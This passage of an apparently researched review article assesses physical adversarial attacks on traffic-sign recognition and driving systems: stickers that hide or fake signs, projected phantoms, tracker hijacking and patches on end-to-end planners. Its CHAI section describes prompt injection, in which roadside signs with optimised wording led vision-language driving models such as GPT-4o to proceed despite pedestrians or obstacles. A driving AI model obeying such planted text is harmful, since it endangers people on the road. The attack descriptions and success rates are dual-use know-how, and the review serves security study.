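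Averages also do not show when the detector fails. Stickers that work best at long range may delay detection without preventing it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a car that first recognises a stop sign at 10 metres may be unable to stop in time, depending on its speed and software.

The outcome also depends on how the software combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to act on the majority of its recent frames. If so, stickers that hide a sign from YOLOv2 in 63 percent of frames could be enough to make the car miss it. If the software instead keeps a sign in memory after one detection, the car might have stopped even for Chen and colleagues' "person" sign, which Faster R-CNN recognised once in 405 frames.

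## Tests on production cars

Outsiders testing a production car can see its display and how it drives, but not its detector's output. An attack on such a car has to defeat both the detector and any software the manufacturer has added after it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published hiding attacks on four car models. Most of the patterns never worked, but two worked every time on one of the cars.

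### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

Wang et al. tested the attacks of Eykholt et al., Zhao et al. and Jia et al., all of which had previously transferred between research models in physical tests. None of the methods had been open-sourced, so Wang et al. rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Against the original target models, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent, compared with published rates of 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later failures.

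The cars' detectors are closed, so Wang and colleagues made the patterns using two open surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Using the three attacks on both surrogates gave six patterns for each type of sign. The group tested the stop-sign patterns on two cars and the 25 mph speed-limit patterns on three, for a total of 30 combinations of pattern and car.

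The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A researcher drove towards each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit there, and repeated the run three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. These cars display a new speed limit only once they pass the sign.

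All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two worked in all three runs, both against C2's stop-sign function. One used Eykholt and colleagues' attack computed against Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack computed against YOLOv5. Each attack failed on C2 when computed against the other surrogate.

Overall, 6 of 90 approaches (6.67 percent) succeeded. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to other research models. The rate on production cars was much lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the papers averaged over frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches.

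Three identical results are weak evidence about any single combination, since three failures in three approaches are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would have changed nothing, because every approach already gave the car many chances to detect the sign. They also estimate that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would change completely. Because the result never varied within a combination, the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 90. Two successes in 30 are compatible with an overall rate of about 1 to 22 percent, still well below 51.6 percent.

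The study overstates how widely its results apply when it estimates that they cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of five brands, but the group tested one model from each of only four, and other models of the same brand may use different cameras and software.

In a press release, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Wang as saying that anyone would need only a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer to defeat sign recognition in autonomous vehicles. The release does not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed.

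### How the cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C1 had lost the sign in every trial, but C2, C3 and C4 always treated it as still present. Ordinary tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, typically retains a lost object for three seconds at most, so these three cars evidently store a sign's type and position and delete them only after passing that position.

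This memory, which the researchers call spatial memorization, makes hiding attacks harder, because they fail if the car stores the sign at any point of the approach, and appearing attacks easier, because the car has to store a false sign only once.

Suppose that a car can normally detect a sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store what it has detected. It covers $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign. Let $h_j$ be the probability that a hiding attack succeeds at chance $j$, and $a_j$ the same probability for an appearing attack. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success for the whole approach are

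$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

The second formula subtracts from 1 the probability that the appearing attack fails every time.

Suppose both attacks succeed half the time and the approach contains five independent chances. The hiding attack then succeeds in about 3 percent of approaches ($0.5^5$) and the appearing attack in about 97 percent ($1 - 0.5^5$). A study that averaged over frames would report 50 percent for both. For any shared success rate $x$ and any number of chances $m \ge 1$, $x^m \le x \le 1-(1-x)^m$, so memory never favours the hiding attack.

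Experiments usually report a rate for each of $n$ equal stretches of road, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres. An average stretch contains $m/n$ chances, so Wang and colleagues raise its rate to that power:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack shows how much depends on $t$. Wang and colleagues printed it and tested it outdoors on YOLOv3, the model for which they had computed it. It hid the stop sign in 84.6 percent of frames within 5 metres, and in 56.6, 82.0, 99.2, 100 and 100 percent of frames in the next five 5-metre stretches. The average is 87.1 percent, so the attack looks very effective.

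A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. If it needs a full second to store a sign, the last 30 metres contain about 2.2 chances, and the exponent is 2.2/6, or 0.373:

$$(0.846 \times 0.566 \times 0.820 \times 0.992 \times 1 \times 1)^{0.373} = 0.390^{0.373} \approx 0.70$$

If 0.05 seconds is enough, there are about 45 chances and the exponent is 7.46. The result is then 0.0009, so the attack hides the sign in about 0.1 percent of approaches instead of 70 percent.

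Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true value of $t$. The parked-car trials show only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph, which gave 45.1 percent for this attack. Because the actual conditions are unknown, this average does not predict the result for any particular car.

Speed matters as much as storage time. At the 5 mph used in the tests, a car that needs one second has 13 chances in 30 metres, and the formula gives about 12 percent instead of 70. The low speed therefore made the car park tests unusually hard for a hiding attack, and a pattern that failed there might work at normal speed on a car with sign memory.

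The formulas also make two doubtful assumptions. One is that outcomes are independent, but consecutive views of a sign are nearly identical, and glare or a bad angle can affect many of them at once. If successes tend to cluster, multiplying the rates underestimates how often the hiding attack works. With a storage time of 0.05 seconds, the true rate could be as high as 56.6 percent, the rate for the weakest stretch.

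The formulas also assume that the share of frames in which an attack works equals its probability of success at each chance. Suppose a camera records 20 frames per second and the car stores a sign only after detecting it in 20 consecutive frames. An attack that independently hides the sign in half the frames would almost always interrupt the sequence, yet the formula gives it only a 50 percent probability. The formulas correctly explain why hiding and appearing attacks differ, but their percentages are rough.

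### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. To support this, they tested all three attacks on six research models other than the surrogates. The patterns worked in an average of 39.1 percent of frames, which the hiding formula reduces to 12.6 percent. The researchers consider this similar to the low rate on real cars, but the calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph. At 5 mph the formula gives practically zero, so the match is partly a coincidence.

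The results for the individual cars fit poorly with the explanation that sign memory is the main protection. C1 has no long-term sign memory yet resisted all six patterns, while C2 has sign memory and was the only car that any pattern fooled. Memory also cannot explain why C2's speed-limit function resisted every attack while its stop-sign function did not, since both store signs.

C1 is an imperfect control. The shortest gap in the memory trials was 20 seconds, so C1 may still keep a sign in memory for a few seconds, long enough to bridge the frames in which a pattern works. The scoring may also have favoured C1, because an attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it, and a brief display may have been enough. Even so, C1's detector must have recognised the altered sign at some point in all 18 approaches, so none of the patterns suppressed detection completely.

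Poor transfer, which is common between research models, is a simpler explanation for much of this. On the cars, each pattern either worked all three times or failed all three times. If each attempt had succeeded independently at a moderate rate, the results would have been more mixed. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether the pattern disturbs the features that the detector uses, and memory seems to turn partial successes into failures.

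C2's two failures are more serious than the low overall rate suggests. At 5 mph, the car takes 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, and it can store a sign in one second or less, so the stickers must have suppressed detection almost continuously. Wang and colleagues speculate that this function was so weak because its makers tuned it to avoid false alarms, or because it uses an old model, as new ones take years to reach production.

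### False signs on two cars in 2025

If the memory formulas are right, appearing attacks should succeed much more often than hiding attacks on real cars. Wang and colleagues calculated a success rate of 64.2 percent per approach for Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack on models it was not designed for, compared with 12.4 percent for the hiding attack. They tested only hiding attacks on real cars.

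Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the same researchers, supplied the missing test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They steered a text-to-image generator towards pictures that a detector mistakes for a sign. The pictures resemble logos or street art. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for genuine signs. Only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find them odd.

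The team drove two production cars of different brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, with the picture directly ahead or to one side. One picture imitated a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. They made ten passes in each scenario while a passenger watched the display. After every pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 percent of passes.

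This is strong evidence that appearing attacks can work on cars now on sale, and it fits the prediction from sign memory. It does not prove that memory was the cause, because the pictures also transferred unusually well between research models. In outdoor tests, six other detectors identified a picture made for YOLOv5 as a stop sign in 64 to 100 percent of frames.

Ma and colleagues do not report driving the cars past an ordinary picture of similar shape and colour, which a car might also have mistaken for a sign. Their simulations partly address this gap, since pictures generated without guidance from a detector fooled research models less than 1 percent of the time, but nobody has tried such pictures on the cars. The team acknowledges that two systems and two types of sign are too few to generalise from.

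### Earlier tests on single cars

Most earlier studies involved one car, and several reported no success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues described what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and aimed to make speed-limit signs that a car would read as a different limit.

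The group displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen and photographed them from many positions. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90 percent of the usable views, then chose by hand which of these to print. On a test track in the Negev desert, they drove one car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 percent of the signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap.

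The 40 percent figure covers only signs that had already passed strict selection, so it greatly overstates the chance that a newly computed pattern will work. Morgulis and colleagues also scored results differently from later studies. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored a sign, although that would be a success for a hiding attack, and as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute. They found that a sign tends to work either repeatedly or not at all, which agrees with the later results on C1 to C4.

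Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) studied lane lines instead of signs. The lab had hacked a Tesla Model S's computer, so unlike the researchers in the sign studies, it could feed images to the car's own network and read the output. To make a real lane line disappear from the car's display, the researchers still had to surround it with patches that a driver would notice. They concluded that the car's lane recognition was robust against this attack.

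Creating a false line was much easier than hiding a real one. Tencent Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road at a junction, and the car, which was steering itself, took them for the continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming lane. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it find damaged lines but could also make it accept a few scattered marks as a line. Sign memory cannot explain why adding a line was easier than hiding one.

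McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (February 2020) reported tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera. Stickers designed to fool a research classifier made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time, and the error persisted even when only a strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3.

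One of the cars could take its cruising speed from the sign, and it began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked. This happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera and could not fool it, although it describes that testing as very limited. The final version of the attack required no optimisation, so it exploits a weakness in reading digits more than a hidden pattern that only a network responds to.

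In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used phantoms, their term for projected or displayed pictures of real objects. A stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement made a Tesla Model X stop in the middle of a road. The car also braked for a projected pedestrian. The attack succeeded again in the same group's *Demo* (2021), with a stop sign shown for half a second on a 42-inch screen. The car's depth sensors had no solid object to detect, so its software must have given the camera's input priority. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that a sign projected from a drone caused a false notification in a separate system, the Mobileye 630 PRO.

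A phantom differs from an adversarial pattern because a person who noticed it would also recognise a stop sign. The detector identifies the picture correctly, and the error lies in treating it as a real sign, so a more robust network would not solve the problem. The 125 milliseconds also roughly indicate how quickly a production car can react to a sign. If the cars with sign memory could store a sign equally fast, the calculation for Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack at 30 mph would give about 6 percent.

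Jia and colleagues reported in 2022 that their attacks worked on an unnamed production car. Sato and colleagues tested an appearing attack on one Tesla model in 2024. Both groups told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once. Jia and colleagues' hiding attack later failed in all 30 approaches with cars C1 to C4, so its earlier success on one car did not generalise to these four.

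| Test | Vehicles | Attack | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One unnamed car | Mislabelled speed limits | About 40% of preselected signs |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla Model S | Hidden and false lane lines | Hiding needed conspicuous patches; false line worked |
| McAfee | Tesla Models S and X from 2016 | Mislabelled speed limit | Repeated successes |
| Nassi and colleagues | Tesla Model X | False stop sign and pedestrian | Car stopped or braked |
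| Wang and colleagues | Four models from 2023 and 2024 | Hidden signs | 6 of 90 approaches |
| Ma and colleagues | Two unnamed cars | False signs | 97% of passes |

Hiding attacks have mostly failed on production cars, while attacks that add or change something have often succeeded. Selective publication probably exaggerates the contrast, since a group that fails to fool its one test car has little to publish. Wang and colleagues' study is less prone to this bias because they chose the attacks in advance and reported every combination.

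### How manufacturers responded

Tesla told reporters that the lane-sticker attack was unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review. Mobileye responded to the tape experiment by saying that human drivers can also be fooled, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). Mobileye's argument is somewhat persuasive for tape that makes a 3 look more like an 8, but not very persuasive for stickers that leave a sign fully legible to people.

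In a statement quoted in News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone but would check them against sources such as crowdsourced maps. A map can expose a false 85 mph limit on a road whose limit has not changed. It is less useful for temporary signs at roadworks, which may not be on the map yet. Maps cannot have helped C1 to C4 resist the attacks, because no map would include signs that researchers had just put up on a car park roof.

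McAfee informed both companies roughly three months or more before publishing. Neither had plans to fix the older cameras, although Mobileye said newer versions handled such cases. One of the McAfee researchers told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars became fully autonomous, because drivers of existing cars still had to pay attention.

Tesla took a similar position in 2025. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded flashing emergency lights with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and six other driver-assistance systems. They told the companies that research detectors often missed vehicles in the footage. Tesla thanked them but replied that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which pays outsiders to report security flaws.

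### What closed systems hide

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors, so they ran research detectors on footage from a production camera. Their study therefore does not test what the car would have detected. Researchers who test the complete car can see whether a sign appears on the display, but not whether the detector missed it, the software discarded it or a stored detection replaced it. They usually cannot establish whether the detector is a convolutional network.

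The sign studies are also weak evidence about attackers with better access, because all the patterns that failed on C1, C3 and C4 came from surrogate models. A pattern computed against a car's own network might work much better, as white-box attacks on research models usually do. Tencent Keen Security Lab gained that kind of access to a Tesla in 2018, although the lane results show that access does not guarantee an inconspicuous hiding attack.

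Wang and colleagues told C2's manufacturer about the two successful attacks but did not publicly name the car, so other researchers cannot repeat the test or check whether a software update has fixed the problem. The two cars that displayed false signs in 2025 are also unnamed, so the same limits apply to them.

The display results also do not show how the cars would have driven. The attacks on C2 removed a stop sign from the dashboard display, but an attentive driver would still have seen the sign on the road. Of the tests in the table, only those by Tencent Keen Security Lab, McAfee, and Nassi and colleagues made a car steer, accelerate or brake in response to an attack, and all of those tests used Teslas built before 2021.

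## Tests of complete driving systems in simulation

Researchers mostly use closed-loop simulation to find out whether a deceived car would run a stop sign. In these tests, the driving software steers and brakes a simulated car, and the car's new position determines what its sensors register next. Zhu and colleagues placed patches on trucks in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, but their test was not closed-loop. They only captured images from several viewpoints and ran a detector on them, so their results show the effect on the detector but not on a car's driving.

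### From a missed frame to a missed stop

In driving software made of separate modules, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which keeps a continuous record of each object, known as a track. The planner reacts to tracks, not to single boxes. A typical tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes it only after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box. In between, a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction from the object's past motion, keeps estimating where the object is. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, give recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. (They are not the group that made the altered speed-limit signs in 2022.)

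Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and the detector misses the sign in ten consecutive frames. If a track already exists, it survives and the car drives as if nothing had happened. If not, the track forms a third of a second later, when the car is 4.5 metres closer. Whether this matters depends on the braking distance:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. A car travelling at 30 mph stops in 26 metres if it brakes gently at 3.4 m/s², and in 15 metres if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². A car that first tracks the sign at 20 metres can still stop by braking harder, but one that first tracks it at 14 metres will cross the line. Harder braking can therefore make up for about 0.85 seconds of delay, and the tracker keeps following the sign through short gaps in detection. A run of missed detections causes the car to miss its stop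 if it prevents a track from forming in time or lasts long enough for the tracker to delete one.

### Printed signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether three published stop-sign attacks affect a complete driving system. They printed the altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They divided the approach into nine ranges and, using at least 400 frames per range, measured how often each detector found the sign. The lead author later tested the same three attack methods on production cars.

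The simulator supplied the sign's true position in every frame, so the simulated car did not process any images of the sign. A program randomly discarded that position at the detector's measured miss rate for that distance. The remaining software was realistic, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source Apollo system and speed control from openpilot. Each attack had ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and crossing the stop line counted as a violation.

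| Attack | Detector | Frames missed, altered sign | Frames missed, ordinary sign | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 71% | 66% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 0% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 0% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | YOLOv5 | 41% | 26% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% | 0% |

No attack caused a violation. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected a sign bearing Zhao and colleagues' pattern in 90.4 percent of frames. If the camera records 20 frames per second, the car crosses that stretch in about seven frames. A tracker that requires three consecutive detections would then have about a 97 percent chance of creating a track there, in time for the car to stop.

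The figures for ordinary signs, which are averages of the published miss rates over the same nine ranges, suggest that most of the attacks' apparent success came from distances at which the detector could not find an ordinary sign either. YOLOv2 found no ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so any pattern would have counted as a successful attack there. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

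The result is also narrower than the study's headline claim, because it applies only where the car stopped properly for an ordinary sign. Wang and colleagues later left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph for failing this condition. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In further runs of the original attack with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, no violations occurred when the car braked at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with Autoware's. Stopping from 35 mph at this lower rate takes 36 metres, and YOLOv5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so some of these violations might have happened without an attack.

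The driving systems failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. In tests of an unmodified, published T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer from detectors, collisions occurred in an average of 47 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues added the pattern digitally to filmed frames and give no collision rate for ordinary clothing, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

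### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the sign attacks, in a method they call SysAdv, to work where the car has to detect the sign. They made two changes. One corrects the sizes at which the optimisation simulates the sign. Earlier attacks chose these sizes evenly, but a car does not encounter them evenly. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length. At constant speed, the share of frames in which the sign has a given width is therefore

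$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A sign 75 centimetres wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, appears 30 to 37.5 pixels wide between 25 and 20 metres away, and 75 to 150 pixels wide between 10 and 5 metres. A car at constant speed spends the same amount of time in each stretch. But if an attacker samples widths evenly between 30 and 150 pixels, 62.5 percent of the simulated views come from the nearer stretch and 6 percent from the farther one, where the car has to decide whether to brake.

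The other change limits the simulation to distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find an ordinary sign and the shortest braking distance. At closer range, whether the detector finds the sign can no longer cause or prevent a violation.

The group printed and filmed the new patterns and repeated the simulation. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the line.

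| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 100% | Left out | Left out |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | Left out |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is about 70 percent, compared with zero for the original patterns. The size correction alone gave 20 percent and the distance limit alone 28 percent. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car has to react from farther away, where the patterns work best. At 35 mph, hard braking takes about 20 metres, and the new pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98 percent of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car can wait to brake until it is about 10 metres away, and the pattern worked in only 4 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres. The car always stopped at this speed until the group made the pattern smoother. With the smoother pattern, there was one violation in ten runs.

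The overall per-frame rate poorly predicts these outcomes. For YOLOv2, it rose only from 71 to 88 percent, while violations at 25 mph went from none to all ten. At least in simulation, an attacker who knows the car's detector, braking and likely speed can apparently do far more than one would expect from published success rates.

### When misses come in runs

The simulation drew a detection or a miss at random for each frame, independently of the other frames. Like the sign-memory formulas, it therefore does not account for the tendency of misses to cluster, which affects the tracker because it responds to consecutive misses.

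Autoware deletes a track after five consecutive misses. If a detector misses an already tracked sign in half of all frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of such a run within 20 frames, or one second, is 25 percent. If each frame instead has a 90 percent chance of repeating the previous frame's outcome, the overall miss rate is still 50 percent, but the probability rises to 73 percent. If the detector misses the sign in ten of the 20 frames and those ten are consecutive, the tracker is certain to delete the track.

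When patterns are very effective, clustering helps the car instead. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 90 percent of frames, and the tracker needs three consecutive detections to create a track. If frames are independent, the chance of creating a track within 20 frames is only 1.6 percent. If each detection has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to about 26 percent, even though the detector still finds the sign in only a tenth of frames. The coin-toss method therefore probably understates the danger from the original, moderately effective patterns and overstates the danger from the redesigned ones. Wang and colleagues use a separate rate for each five-metre stretch, which captures some of the clustering but not the clustering within a stretch. Replaying the filmed hits and misses in their original order would avoid the problem.

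Other researchers' measurements suggest that long runs do occur. Wu and colleagues printed a SysAdv pattern and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, then hid the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4. At 25 mph, a car would probably have tracked this sign well before the 10-metre braking point. A tracker that deletes after five misses might still drop the sign while the car was braking, whereas one that waits 40 frames would be more likely to keep it. (Cars with long-term sign memory, described in *Tests on production cars*, would keep it longer still.)

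### Moving an object instead of hiding it

Jia and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the attacks of the time had almost no chance of hiding an object from a tracker. With the recommended settings, an attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. If frames are independent, an attack with a 98 percent success rate per frame has only a 30 percent chance of doing this. At the 72 percent rate that Zhao and colleagues reached on the road, the chance is about three in a billion.

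Their alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the way the tracker matches boxes. The attack erases the real box around a car ahead and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box overlaps the expected position enough for the tracker to accept it, so the Kalman filter estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track has drifted too far to match the real box. The tracker keeps the false track for up to two seconds and needs another 0.2 seconds of detections before it creates a new one for the real car.

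On 20 street videos, the attack needed two to three frames on average. When it controlled three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. The attack could make a parked car appear to pull out, which might trigger emergency braking, or make a car ahead appear to leave the lane. The second error seems less dangerous by itself, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. The videos were recordings, so no car reacted to either error.

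*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested how a comparable position error affects braking in the CARLA simulator. Two cars shared lidar-based data, and one sent false data that shifted the reported position of a stopped vehicle by up to half a metre, out of the other car's lane. The error passed through tracking and prediction, and the other car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. A tracker handles a missing box as a temporary gap, but nothing comparable flags a false box in a plausible place.

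### Two pedestrians with half a pattern each

An appearing attack also has to last long enough to affect the car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for a false stop sign on pedestrians' T-shirts. They hid it in a picture of a red camellia, which they put on one pedestrian or split between two who lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The pedestrians stood still or walked alongside the car.

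With one pedestrian, walking or standing, the car never made a full stop for a false sign in ten runs. Two standing pedestrians did not make it stop either, but two walking together did in 5 of 10 runs. The researchers attribute these stops to walking, which kept the pattern in view while the car slowed down more and more.

The controls make it doubtful that the adversarial pattern caused the stops. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, neither result is significantly different from the 5 in 10 for the adversarial flower. The plain flower also produced a higher ratio of stop-sign to pedestrian reports than the adversarial one. On YOLOv5, the model for which the group had computed the pattern, the adversarial flower worked in 33 percent of images and the plain one in less than 1 percent.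 The experiment is fairly good evidence that movement matters, but weak evidence that the pattern transferred.

The choice of driving agent also limits the result. The group considered 27 agents and found only one, SimLingo, that reliably stopped at stop signs and kept driving when there were none. SimLingo interprets the scene with a language model, so the experiment did not test a conventional convolutional detector. SimLingo also reported stop signs near the junction when no pedestrians were there.

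### Cameras combined with lidar, and end-to-end driving

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and does not register printed colours as a camera does, so it might help detect when a camera has been fooled. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the two sensors, but they do not regard this as a fundamental defence, citing a 2021 attack on both at once.

Giving a network both camera and lidar data does not ensure that it uses one to correct the other. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end systems that combine cameras with lidar. Their attacks, none of which was a printed pattern, were blur of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital perturbations that create ghost objects.

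They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route after one such collision scores 60. With blur in every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. With blur in every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

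The results for the subtler attacks are erratic. Strong electromagnetic interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost at once, but the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. Interfuser scored 100 under several attacks but only 74 without any, because in the run without an attack it stopped needlessly and ran out of time. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, so differences of 20 or 30 points may be due to chance, though the collapse under continuous blur is too large for that. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to an added controller that enforces safety rules.

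Printed-style patches can also affect end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a planned path without a separate list of detected objects. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7 to 33.3 percent and that of a third from 8.3 to 25 percent, while a random texture changed none of the rates. These percentages would fit a sample of only twelve scenes, in which case each increase amounts to two more collisions. Across the wider set of drives, the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8 percent of cases, up from 4.9 percent. End-to-end planners are evidently still vulnerable to patches, and they lack a tracker's explicit rules for ignoring brief errors, although a network may learn something similar.

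### Signs that address the driving model

Driving systems that include a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, have a further weakness because they can read text in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written instructions in the scene and tested whether the model followed them. A human driver can also read such a sign, but would not take it as permission to drive into a crossing full of people.

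One target was DriveLM, a method that asks a language model a series of questions about the camera images and derives the car's next action from the answers. When pedestrians were crossing, the model correctly chose to brake. In two examples, simple signs reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed" did not change its answer, but "Proceed" in different colours did. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched automatically for effective wording and colours, using only the model's answers. On images not used in the search, GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted 82 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without a sign. For the smaller open model InternVL, the rate rose from 33 to 51 percent.

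The group also tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92 percent with the sign beside it, and 4 percent with no sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to do so.

The attack on DriveLM with GPT-4o depended more on wording than on appearance. It succeeded 66 percent of the time with well-chosen words in plain black and white, 58 percent with randomly chosen words in optimised colours, and 84 percent with both well-chosen words and optimised colours. Training a network to resist small pixel changes would therefore not address the main cause. However, these are model-level results, based on the action the model outputs for individual images. A car that queried the model repeatedly,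 or had a separate braking system, might not act on one bad answer.

### Emergency braking and human drivers

Most cars with driver assistance have both a human driver and automatic emergency braking, which many attack studies leave out. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added both to a simulation of openpilot. They did not display any patches. They altered the driving model's output by amounts that earlier patch studies had reported, making the car ahead appear 10 to 38 metres farther away, bending the steering path, or both. Every run ended in an accident when nothing intervened. (Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs did, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly.)

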